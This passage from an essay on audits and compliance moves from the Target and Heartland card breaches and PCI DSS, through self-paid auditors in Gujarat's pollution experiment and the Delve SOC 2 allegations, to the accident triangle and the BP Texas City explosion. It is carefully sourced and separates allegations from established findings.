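The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) used testimony and press accounts to reconstruct what happened next. It was written before Target had finished its own forensic examination.

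Around the time of the certificate, or somewhat earlier, attackers emailed malicious software to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, and stole its password for Target's network. Fazio needed access for billing and project management. Its antivirus software was reportedly a free program meant for individual consumers that did not scan in real time.

The attackers entered Target's network on November 12. It is unclear how they got from the edge of the network to the cash registers, but Target had apparently not isolated the sensitive parts. Between November 15 and 28 they tested their software on a few registers, and by November 30 it was on most of Target's registers. The software read card details from a register's memory just before they were encrypted.

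Target had several chances to stop the theft:

- Visa had published warnings in April and August 2013 about this type of attack on retailers.
- Target's own security staff had reportedly raised concerns about weaknesses in the payment system.
- Around November 28 its antivirus program detected malicious behaviour on a server.
- On November 30, and again around December 2, a newer detection system made by FireEye sent urgent alerts about the software that would carry the data out. The security team did not act on them. The system could have deleted the software automatically, but Target had not allowed it to.

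The thieves began extracting the data on December 2. Target's managers learned of the breach ten days later from the Department of Justice and announced it on December 19. The thieves had taken 40 million card numbers, along with names, addresses and other details of up to 70 million customers.

Target soon faced nearly 100 lawsuits. In one of them, two banks sued Trustwave as well as Target. Finextra's *PCI security vendor Trustwave named in Target breach suit* reports the banks' allegation that Trustwave had given Target a clean bill of health in September and had missed clear weaknesses.

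Target's chief financial officer cited the September certificate in testimony to the Senate. The company's annual report said more precisely that an independent assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant. The contractor's password gave access to a different part of the network.

### Was any breached company compliant?

Visa maintained that the standard had not failed at Heartland, because Heartland had not been meeting it. Payment Tidbits' *Heartland Lawsuit Dismissed* (2009) quotes Adrian Phillips, a senior risk officer at Visa, as saying that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. Verizon's investigators have said the same of the breaches they examined. Critics answer that if investigators judge the standard unmet after every breach, no breach can count as evidence against it.

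Phillips may well have been right about the facts. An investigator who arrives after a theft already knows how the thieves got in and, with hundreds of test procedures to apply, will probably find that the company fails at least one. Finding a failure doesn't show whether it helped the thieves or whether it existed on the day the assessor signed.

Dated records could settle much of this. If backups and change logs show a firewall in place on the day of the assessment and missing a month later, the company let its defences lapse. If the firewall was missing on both days, the assessor overlooked the problem or ignored it. If the company was meeting every relevant requirement when the thieves got in, the standard has a gap. A sceptic could reasonably ask Visa to publish, for each breach, when each unmet requirement lapsed and whether meeting it would have stopped the theft. A stricter test would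 give investigators the files of breached and unbreached companies without telling them which were which.

A lapse in compliance after certification is the weakest explanation for the Heartland breach. Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009) says that the company fell out of compliance some time after its April 2008 assessment. But the flaw in the web form was years older than that assessment, and intruders were already in the corporate network by then. Heartland also insisted, in a statement reproduced in *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant* (2009), that nothing significant had changed between the April certificate and the start of the intrusion into its payment system in May. Heartland was defending itself, but Visa's findings support this claim. According to iTnews' *Trustwave sued for $40m over Heartland PCI-DSS checks*, Visa listed a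 missing firewall and default passwords among the violations. A company is unlikely to have had a firewall in April and none in May, so if the list is accurate, the assessment was probably faulty. However, the list became prominent through a lawsuit by insurers, who stood to recover $30 million if the assessor was at fault.

The standard also seems to have had a gap. American Banker's *Heartland Breach Highlights Processing's New Data Risks* (2009) reported that the hackers installed their software at a point where the rules allowed unencrypted card data. Carr's main technical response was to encrypt the data along its whole route. He also urged companies to make the scope of their audits wide enough, since the thieves had reached the payment network through another network.

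Target is harder to classify. The Senate staff pointed to requirements that Target may not have met, such as changing default accounts and monitoring critical files. The standard also required two-factor authentication (a password plus a second check, such as a code sent to a phone) for remote access to payment networks. But the contractor logged in to a billing system that was not technically part of the payment network, so Target may have met that requirement and still left the route open. The ignored alerts were a different kind of failure. An assessor can confirm in September that a company has alarms and a plan for responding to them, but not that its staff will follow the plan on November 30.

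No document shows that managers at either company cut back on security because it had been certified. Heartland had recently increased its spending, and Target had bought a detection system that worked. But the certificates plainly did not prompt anyone to look harder. In February 2008, weeks after Heartland's staff had been fighting the payroll attack, its president, Robert Baldwin, told analysts that the company had once been able to imagine a disaster like the theft of 45 million card numbers from the retailer TJ Maxx. "We don't see that anymore," he added. He was discussing the recent spending on security, however, not the certificate.

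### Compliant on the day, and over the year

A company that passes in April may no longer meet the standard in October. Verizon measures this with interim assessments, which take place some months before the annual one. Nearly all the companies in its data had passed an earlier annual assessment.

| Year | Companies meeting every requirement at the interim check | Average share of controls not in place |
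|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The middle column looks alarming partly because missing a single control makes a company non-compliant. In 2023 the average company was missing fewer than one control in twenty.

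About 90 percent of companies fully met the requirement to encrypt card data sent over public networks, but only 48 percent fully met the one on regular testing. The largest single gap was in vulnerability scans, where more than a third of the checks failed. Encryption mostly keeps working once it is set up, but someone has to run the scans every quarter. Verizon writes that many organizations took a "fire and forget" approach, and that some attend to their controls only when the annual assessment is near.

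This is the closest the card industry's data comes to showing that a pass reduced effort (the *w* of the first section), but it isn't proof. Proof would require knowing how often the same companies ran scans before they were certified, and some may never have run any.

The sample is also small. Verizon's published percentages and totals fit about 65 assessments in 2023 and 35 in 2022, so the 14.3 percent represents about nine companies. Verizon warns that the data, which come from six assessment firms, may not represent all companies. Verizon also thinks preparations for the new version of the standard probably contributed to the fall in 2023.

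Even so, the figures weaken the claim that non-compliance explains the breaches. If compliance gave no protection and thieves chose victims at random from companies like those in the 2023 data, about 86 percent of victims would still be non-compliant, and there would be a 21 percent chance that ten victims in a row were all non-compliant. In an earlier Verizon report, cited by Digital Transactions, 92.5 percent of companies had failed the interim check, which would raise that chance to 46 percent. A run of a hundred would be much harder to attribute to chance, but it would be evidence that compliance protects companies only if investigators had examined victims no more closely than assessors examine everyone else. A forensic team that spends six weeks on one breach, as Heartland's did, is looking much more closely.

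### Does compliance make a breach less likely?

Compliance with payment-card security rules probably protects a company to some extent, since one that installs patches and changes default passwords is harder to break into than one that does neither. The size of the effect is less certain. Verizon, which sells compliance assessments, has long presented compliance as protection. In its 2018 report, which recorded the first fall in full compliance in six years, it warned that businesses were becoming more vulnerable to cybercrime, according to Information Security Buzz's *Payment Security Compliance Drops For The First Time In Six Years* (2018).

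Comparing breach rates between compliant and non-compliant companies would not show whether the standard prevents breaches. Companies that stay compliant all year tend to have more money and better managers, so they might suffer fewer breaches even without a standard. Big processors undergo the most thorough assessments, but they also hold the most card numbers and so attract the most skilled thieves. A company with good monitoring may also report a breach that a careless one would never notice.

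The way the card networks enforce the standard also distorts the evidence. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* describes a case in which an appeals court observed that a non-compliant merchant might never suffer a breach, and that the networks never levy assessments for non-compliance alone. Forensic investigators seldom have reason to visit a non-compliant merchant that hasn't been breached, so their files contain many companies that failed the standard and lost data but very few that failed it and came to no harm.

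### What version 4 changed

The Council published version 4.0 in March 2022. It replaced the old version two years later, and many of its new requirements became compulsory only after March 31, 2025. A minor revision, 4.0.1, did not add or remove any requirements, according to the Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*.

McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change* describes the new version as turning compliance from an annual snapshot into a continuous effort. Under the changes listed in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022), companies must review their logs with automated tools. They must also detect and promptly repair failures of critical security controls, a duty that previously applied only to service providers such as Heartland. And they must use a risk analysis to decide how often to perform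 some recurring tasks, including certain log reviews and malware scans.

Some of the changes bear directly on the two breaches. A company with a public web application could previously choose to have it reviewed periodically for weaknesses. It now needs an automated system that continually detects and blocks attacks, which might have caught the injection at Heartland. Anyone who enters the part of a network that holds card data must now pass more than one identity check. That would have hindered Target's intruders, though possibly not at the billing system where they first logged in. The duty to repair failed controls would not have helped Target much, because its alarms had not failed.

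Verizon adds that assessors must now see evidence that a company can quickly find and fix controls that have slipped. It says this was always the intent of the standard, but earlier versions did not state it explicitly. Whether a control will stay in place is still largely the assessor's opinion, which depends on how far the assessor is willing to probe. Version 4 gives that opinion more weight in one respect, because a new "customized approach" lets a company meet the objective of a requirement by its own method. This allows a careful company to build something better suited to its systems, but it can also help a careless company argue that what it already has is good enough.

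Verizon wrote in 2024 that it was too early to tell whether companies would keep controls in place for longer under version 4. Its figures for 2023 all come from assessments under the old version.

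## Audits paid for by the company being audited

In nearly all auditing, as in the card industry, the company being audited chooses its auditor, agrees the fee and decides whether to rehire the auditor the next year. The people who rely on the report, such as investors, regulators and customers, usually have no say in these decisions. An auditor who finds something wrong helps them but may lose the client.

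Hardly anyone in the business would deny that it is awkward for a company to pay its own auditor. It is harder to establish how much damage this does, because someone who has only the report can't tell whether it is true.

### Auditing the controls instead of the work

From the 1980s, British governments extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, traced the rise of auditing to political demands for accountability and argued that auditors could not deliver as much as those demands assumed. He attributed much of the problem to what auditors examine.

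Suppose an auditor has three days to find out whether the nurses in a hospital wash their hands. The auditor can't watch every nurse, so he or she checks the hospital's own controls, such as a written policy, a register of who attended the training, and a form that each ward manager signs every month. Power called this "the control of control". If the papers are in order, the auditor reports that the hospital has a sound system for hand hygiene, which reassures the health ministry, although the auditor still doesn't know whether the nurses wash their hands.

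The hospital's managers learn what the auditor needs and create more forms, because an activity that leaves no record earns no credit. Meyer and Rowan had described a display kept separate from the real work, but Power thought audits could also change the work itself, often in ways nobody intended.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997) describes something similar in British universities, where audits examine the education of students less than the institution's provision for it. The paper is also the source of a much-quoted sentence: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This restates an observation about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. A university's pass rate may be a fair guide to its teaching as long as nothing depends on it. Once funding depends on the pass rate, the simplest way to raise it may be to set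 easier exams, which does not improve the teaching.

Both arguments are persuasive, perhaps too persuasive, since nearly everyone who has worked in a large organization can supply an example. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024), Power took up three criticisms of his earlier book: that it was mostly about Britain, that it did not explain how the effects of auditing persist and change, and that it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the outcome one wants to explain. A researcher who studies only audits that look like empty rituals will conclude that audits are empty rituals, because the sample leaves out those that uncovered a fraud or led someone to shut a leaking valve.

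Power's reply is a model of how audit trails take shape inside organizations. It most directly addresses the missing mechanism and is less useful to people who have to design an audit and want to know when audits work. Designers need comparisons of audits that differ in a known respect, preferably with an independent measurement of whatever the auditors were supposed to check.

### Gujarat's old system

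Gujarat, in western India, had three of the country's five most polluted rivers when four economists began working with its pollution regulator in 2009. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes their experiment, which is the best available evidence on what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its auditor.

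The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulated about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that inspections were failing and ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the Board.

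The court had seen the danger of a conflict of interest and added safeguards. Each audit team needed four members with suitable degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years running. The Board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and it could close a plant that filed none. (In the United States, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended compulsory rotation of company auditors in 2002. Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat already had a version.)

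The audits didn't work very well, and everyone involved knew it. The Board thought the reports too unreliable to use, so its staff barely reviewed them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the Board never followed up on them.

Visiting a textile plant three times, taking every sample and paying a laboratory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, about $800 at the time. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. At that price an auditor could not have been taking all the samples, so some of the numbers in the reports must not have come from samples taken at the plant.

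### The new arrangement

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers assigned about half at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the rest carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
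- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-check a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants had no warning of the re-checks, and the results did not affect their pay. For once, a large number of paid audits could be compared with a second measurement of the same chimneys and drains.

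### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met this limit, and 73 percent of the reported readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit.

Only 19 percent of the re-checked readings fell in that band, and 59 percent were over the limit. This counts against two innocent explanations for the pattern: that managers saved money by cleaning their chimneys just enough to pass, or that the regulator set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. In either case, the true readings would have bunched in the same band.

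The auditors also overstated pollution at some plants. The re-checks found more very clean chimneys than the audits had. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to record a narrow pass by default than to take a proper sample and document an excellent result. An auditor who only wanted to hide pollution would have had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so these auditors seem to have been reporting numbers that would cause no trouble for anyone.

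The new system made the reports much more accurate. The published estimates for all pollutants combined allow a rough calculation of how reliable a pass was under each arrangement.

| All pollutants, second year | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings the auditors reported within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit on re-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Excess passes | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
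| Smallest possible share of passes that were false | 34% | 8% |

The last row is the excess divided by the reported passes. It is a minimum, because each compliant reading that an auditor wrongly failed would mean one more false pass than the excess shows. Under the old system, a regulator who knew nothing about a reading could put the chance that it was within the limit at 56 percent, and a pass from the auditor could raise that to 66 percent at most. Under the new system, a pass could raise it from about 62 percent to as much as 92 percent.

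This failure differs from the one Power described. The Gujarat auditors' job was to measure the pollution itself, with standard equipment and against a limit set by law, rather than to check a management system. On Power's account, that ought to be the better sort of audit, but they did it badly until somebody changed who hired them and who checked their work. Strathern's sentence fits this case better. The legal limit had become a target, but it was the auditors who aimed for it, through the readings they wrote down, and the plants hardly needed to do anything.

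Better auditors cannot explain the improvement. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year (nine in the first), and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one. These firms could evidently report high readings when it was in their interest to be honest. Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are close to a client's interests cannot be impartial however hard they try, and that may still be true in other settings.

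It is less clear which part of the package produced the results. The researchers introduced the first three parts together because the sample was too small to test each separately and they doubted that the parts would work alone. Without re-checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money or return some of it to the plant. Even with re-checks, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable to auditors who were not randomly assigned. Reported pollution under the new system fell through the first year, then jumped when the researchers added the bonus for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus had an additional effect, though the researchers had not randomized its timing.

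The new system did not make auditors completely honest. They still placed 39 percent of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, while the re-checks put 14 percent there. Plants also knew when the auditors were coming, so they could run their filters just for that day.

### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports this as a 28 percent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

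The average effect is partly due to a few plants in the comparison group with very high readings. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also heavily polluted.

The share of readings within the legal limit, however, rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The plants that reduced their pollution were the very dirty ones, and most of them seem to have stayed over the limit.

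The Board's own files contain a possible explanation. When its inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases. When they found more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. Plant managers presumably knew this, and honest audits made them pay attention to the limit that could get their electricity cut off, which was far laxer than the legal one.

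The experiment shows that paid auditors can be made to report truthfully, and that truthful reports change plants' behaviour. It does not show whether passing an audit makes a careful plant less careful, because both groups had audits. Among the cleaner three-quarters of plants, emissions were about the same under the two systems.

Gujarat is also a favourable case because a re-check can expose a false report. Two competent people who sample the same drain with the same instrument a few days apart should get roughly the same answer, whereas no instrument measures the security of a software company. The study lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues mention that, given longer, the colleges doing the re-checks might start colluding with the auditors.

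Even so, the new arrangement looked like good value. The researchers estimated that it cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### What the regulators kept

In 2015 the Board extended random assignment to the whole state. According to J-PAL, software now picks each plant's auditor at random, so neither the auditor nor the Board's officials can choose, and the plant pays a fixed price.

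India's national government later adopted part of this approach. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which also require auditors to be assigned at random. The rules bar auditors from having financial or family ties to the business they audit, and from auditing their own earlier work. But they leave the amount of the fee, and how it reaches the auditor, to later guidelines. An auditor's listed tasks also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the business itself, which seems inconsistent with random assignment.

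Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) compared the rules with the Gujarat results and pointed out that the rules do not address how auditors are paid. It also reported that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. The ministry says the audits only supplement government inspection, which correctly presents them as a minimum. But with nearly half the posts vacant, officials may find it hard not to treat an auditor's report as sufficient.

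Duflo and colleagues caution that the Gujarat result may not hold in other industries, though they believe the underlying conflict of interest exists wherever companies pay for their own audits, and they point to some evidence from finance. One study they cite compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies. Investors paid one agency and the rated companies paid the other, and the ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Reputation, however, gives auditors a reason to be accurate. Even in Gujarat there were signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, presumably because some plants wanted a report that people would believe.

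### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports attest

A young software company that wants to sell to a bank will eventually be asked for its SOC 2 report. SOC 2 is a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and the controls it uses to protect customers' data, such as who may log in to what, how staff approve changes to the software, and what happens when someone leaves. An independent accounting firm then gives an opinion. A "Type 1" report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A "Type 2" report also covers whether they operated over a period, often three months to a year, and lists the auditor's tests.

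ISO 27001 is an international standard with a similar purpose. A certificate states that a company has a management system for finding its information-security risks, deciding what to do about them and reviewing the results.

Both are close to what Power had in mind, since the auditor mainly examines how the company controls itself. Neither states that nobody can break in. A careful reader of a SOC 2 report can learn a good deal from the description of the system, the list of tests and any exceptions the auditor found, but most people only want to know whether the company has a report.

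No law requires either document, but customers do. Constantin's *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (2026) covered a campaign by Scytale, which sells compliance services. During New York's technology week, Scytale used billboards and a truck with an LED screen to tell founders that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it. The threat was a lost sale rather than a break-in. Scytale has an obvious interest in stressing lost deals, but the pitch would not work if founders had never been in that position.

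The report is worth roughly as much to the founder as the contracts it lets the company sign. As long as buyers can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, either leads to the same contracts, and the superficial one is cheaper and faster. Gujarat's plants had much the same incentive.

### The accusations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and it went through the well-known startup programme Y Combinator. The company promised that artificial intelligence would get customers through SOC 2 and similar frameworks in days instead of months. In July 2025 it raised $32 million in a round led by the investment firm Insight Partners.

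In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve of faking the process. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve – Fake Compliance as a Service*, claimed to work for one of Delve's customers and to have compared notes with people at others. They had begun to investigate after an email told hundreds of customers that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their draft audit reports and other confidential material. The central accusations are these:

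- Delve's software offered customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, a risk assessment with ten standard risks, and records of simulated security incidents.
- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, before any auditor had reviewed the customer.
- Nearly all customers over six months went through two audit firms, which signed what they received.
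- Delve published a web page for each customer listing security measures that the customer did not have. DeepDelver's company could publish its page before doing any work.

The second accusation is the most serious for the value of the reports. The rules for these engagements require the auditor to be independent of whoever set up the controls. If a company that helps set up the controls also judges them, no audit has taken place, even if every control is sound.

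Delve denied the allegations. AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception* reproduces the company's statement to TechCrunch, which said that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from a network of independent, accredited firms that other compliance platforms also use. Delve said it gave customers templates to help them document their processes, as its competitors do, and that "Draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence.'" Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarity of the reports to standard industry templates.

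TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* reports that DeepDelver later presented alleged evidence, including a video and Slack messages.

Both sides agree that Delve gave customers pre-written documents and introduced many customers to auditors, but they disagree about what happened next. A customer can safely use a template for board minutes to record what people said at a real meeting, but clicking "accept" without holding the meeting creates false evidence. A shared template could explain some of the similar wording in hundreds of reports, but identical test results for companies with different systems would be much harder to explain.

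The auditors' working papers could probably settle it. They should show what evidence each auditor received, when it arrived, and whether the conclusions already existed by then. Another way would be a re-check on the Gujarat model, in which someone picks fifty customers at random and checks ten specific claims from each report, such as that all laptops have encrypted disks. DeepDelver claims that some laptops at the writer's own company lacked disk encryption and that Delve signed off on its compliance with American health-privacy law anyway, but one customer's story can't show how common that was.

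### Why a customer would go along with it

DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve may be more useful here than the accusations, because the writer admits to unflattering things. Delve first asked for $15,000, then lowered the price to $13,000 and, once a competitor came up, to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) included. The writer saw many warning signs in hindsight, but at the time the writer's company wanted to get the job done and move on.

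Two hundred hours of expert work for a fraction of $6,000 would be a remarkable bargain. The comparison with Gujarat's cut-price audits is hard to resist, but it isn't conclusive. Software really can reduce the cost of collecting evidence, and a startup with $32 million in the bank may sell at a loss to win customers, which is roughly what Delve's salespeople told this one they would be doing. (According to DeepDelver, the penetration test never took place.)

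The writer's colleagues then found that Delve's standard policies described protections their company did not have. Nobody had time to rewrite the policies, so they adopted them anyway, knowing that this would "technically be lying" to anyone who asked to see them. They worried that an auditor would object, but Delve's staff reassured them that no customer had ever failed and reminded them which famous startups had used the same process.

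If this account is accurate, the customer's managers had a fairly good idea that the paperwork did not match the company, and they accepted it because the sale required it. In the first section's terms, they used the report as a permission slip without much reification, since they don't seem to have mistaken it for security. However, the account comes from one anonymous person with a grievance, and other customers may have believed in good faith that they had passed a real audit.

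The withdrawn effort, *w*, may also be the buyer's. The startup may have had little security work to cut, but the security team at the bank buying from it might have spent a week questioning the startup, and may skip this once a clean report arrives. The risk then grows at the bank, which didn't hire the auditor and did nothing wrong. No study appears to have measured how often buyers cut their own checks for this reason.

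### Break-ins at LiteLLM and Context AI

Later in March 2026, attackers got malware into LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets developers connect their software to many different language models. TechCrunch pointed out that LiteLLM had used Delve for its security certifications, and the timing made it easy to connect the attack with Delve. A breach in April involved Context AI, an AI startup, and Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Both incidents raise the question of how much assurance a compliance report had provided.

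It is established that LiteLLM was attacked and that it was Delve's customer, but not that its use of Delve led to the attack. To show that it did, an investigator would need to find out how the attackers got in, and show that LiteLLM's report described a protection against that route and that the protection was missing. Even then, Delve would be to blame only if a competent auditor would have noticed that it was missing.

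A genuine report might well have made no difference. Suppose an honest auditor had spent a month at a company like LiteLLM, picked 25 software changes from the past six months and confirmed that a second engineer had approved each one. If the company skipped approval for 2 percent of its changes, a sample of 25 would miss the problem about 60 percent of the time. Even if every change was approved, an attacker who stole the password for publishing new versions could bypass the approval process. Heartland's auditors did examine a real system, but they overlooked a flaw in a web form year after year.

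Context AI's breach is likewise weak evidence about the scandal, even though it came soon afterward, because companies with sound SOC 2 reports also get broken into. Nobody has published a comparison showing whether Delve's customers suffered more breaches than similar companies that used other firms.

### Where the case stands

Delve has lost customers and backers. Inc. named Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x among the startups that said they were moving to its rivals. Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and Delve's chief operating officer, Selin Kocalar, wrote on X that the two had "parted ways", according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. These departures show damage to Delve's reputation, but an investor may leave because it has seen proof of wrongdoing or because it wants to avoid bad publicity.

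The accusation that Delve fabricated evidence and wrote its customers' audit conclusions remains unproven. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* still described it as an allegation in May 2026, and no prosecutor, regulator or professional body appears to have publicly charged Delve or made a finding against it since then.

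## The accident triangle and the BP Texas City explosion

The regulator in Gujarat was tracking the right thing but received false readings. Managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, seem to have had fairly accurate injury figures, but the injury rate was the wrong measure to rely on. It was low and improving, and BP's executives took comfort from it until March 2005, when an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people.

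### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety staff usually draw these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top and the 300 accidents without injury at the base.

A factory worker who slips on spilled oil usually gets up unhurt, sometimes bruises an elbow and rarely breaks a hip. The same oil causes all three outcomes, so cleaning it up after a harmless slip also prevents the broken hip. Most workplaces have too few serious injuries to learn much from, so they use the triangle to learn from harmless slips and minor injuries, which happen more often.

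In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) separate the theory's claim that less severe accidents are more numerous from its claim that mild and severe accidents have similar causes. Heinrich believed both, and by the 1950 edition of his book he wrote that repeated accidents without injury inevitably lead to a major one. Managers then added their own inference that if minor and major accidents rise and fall together, a company with few minor injuries must be in little danger of a disaster.

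In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, recalls noticing in the late 1980s that the hazards killing workers had nothing to do with the sprains and strains in the injury reports. When Taubitz and colleagues told senior management, the accident triangle was "a huge barrier" because many people in the industry thought that driving minor injuries almost to zero would somehow eliminate deaths as well.

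Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because the original data are not available. ISHN's *Preventing death on the job* says the numbers have never been scientifically validated but have appealed to safety professionals for years as "intuitively plausible".

### Rules that firms learn and rules that they borrow

Managers have good reasons to like short rules. *Rational Heuristics* (2011), by the management researchers Christopher Bingham and Kathleen Eisenhardt, examines six young technology companies from Finland, the United States and Singapore as they expanded abroad. Much of what the companies learned from entering one country after another took the form of simple rules, at first about which markets to choose and how to enter them, and later about timing and priorities. The companies kept revising these rules as they gained experience.

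Six companies are too few to show that simple rules work better than detailed plans. But a company that enters the wrong country usually finds out within a year or two, and can then change the rule it used to choose that country.

Other rules spread without such a test. Eric Abrahamson's *Management Fashion* (1996), a work of theory, argues that consultants, business schools and the business press compete to promote techniques that look rational and up to date. Managers adopt them partly because other people expect competent managers to use them. Abrahamson's fashions are short-lived, so the accident triangle, which has lasted for most of a century, is not a typical example. Still, a manager can adopt a rule this way knowing that other companies use it but not whether it works.

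Relying on the injury rate involved both kinds of rule. A company that works hard to prevent falls may see its injuries decline within months, so its managers learn from their own results that the effort works. They have borrowed the belief that the injury rate also indicates the risk of an explosion. Most refineries go many years without a major explosion, so the managers' experience seldom contradicts this belief.

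Injury rates were also easy to obtain. After the Texas City explosion, BP commissioned a review of its five American refineries, led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, noted that American regulators required companies to record injuries and that BP and its competitors had long compared their injury rates. There was no generally accepted measure of the danger of explosions.

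The panel distinguished between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other hazards that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, and preventing them depends on things such as plant design, pipe inspections, reliable alarms and trained operators. A company can be good at personal safety and bad at process safety, because measures like hard hats and handrails don't stop a tower from overflowing.

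### The explosion

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how a crew restarted a 170-foot distillation tower on the morning of March 23, 2005, after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours, they pumped flammable liquid into the tower without letting any out, although the written procedure required them to send some of it to storage.

The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood 158 feet high, but the control room's screen showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Managers knew before the restart that the gauge was faulty but did not have it repaired. The operators were probably tired after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

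Liquid then spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the outside of the tower. Its weight roughly tripled the pressure at the bottom of the pipe, and three relief valves opened for six minutes. They sent the liquid to a drum with a 113-foot stack, a design from the 1950s that was open to the air. A modern system would have led to a flare, which burns off dangerous vapour. The drum filled up and flammable liquid shot out of the stack. As it fell, it formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

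The blast came at 1:20 p.m., killing 15 people and injuring another 180. It forced 43,000 people to stay indoors and caused financial losses of more than $1.5 billion. Everyone who died was a contractor working in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. The contractors had no part in the restart. BP's rules required managers to clear the area of anyone not involved before a restart and to sign a checklist confirming it, but nobody carried out any of the steps.

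### Budget cuts and warnings

BP had acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. An internal BP analysis found that annual capital spending there had dropped by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending by 41 percent over much of the same period. After the merger, BP told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25 percent. The manager of another refinery considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. Its central training staff shrank from 28 people to eight.

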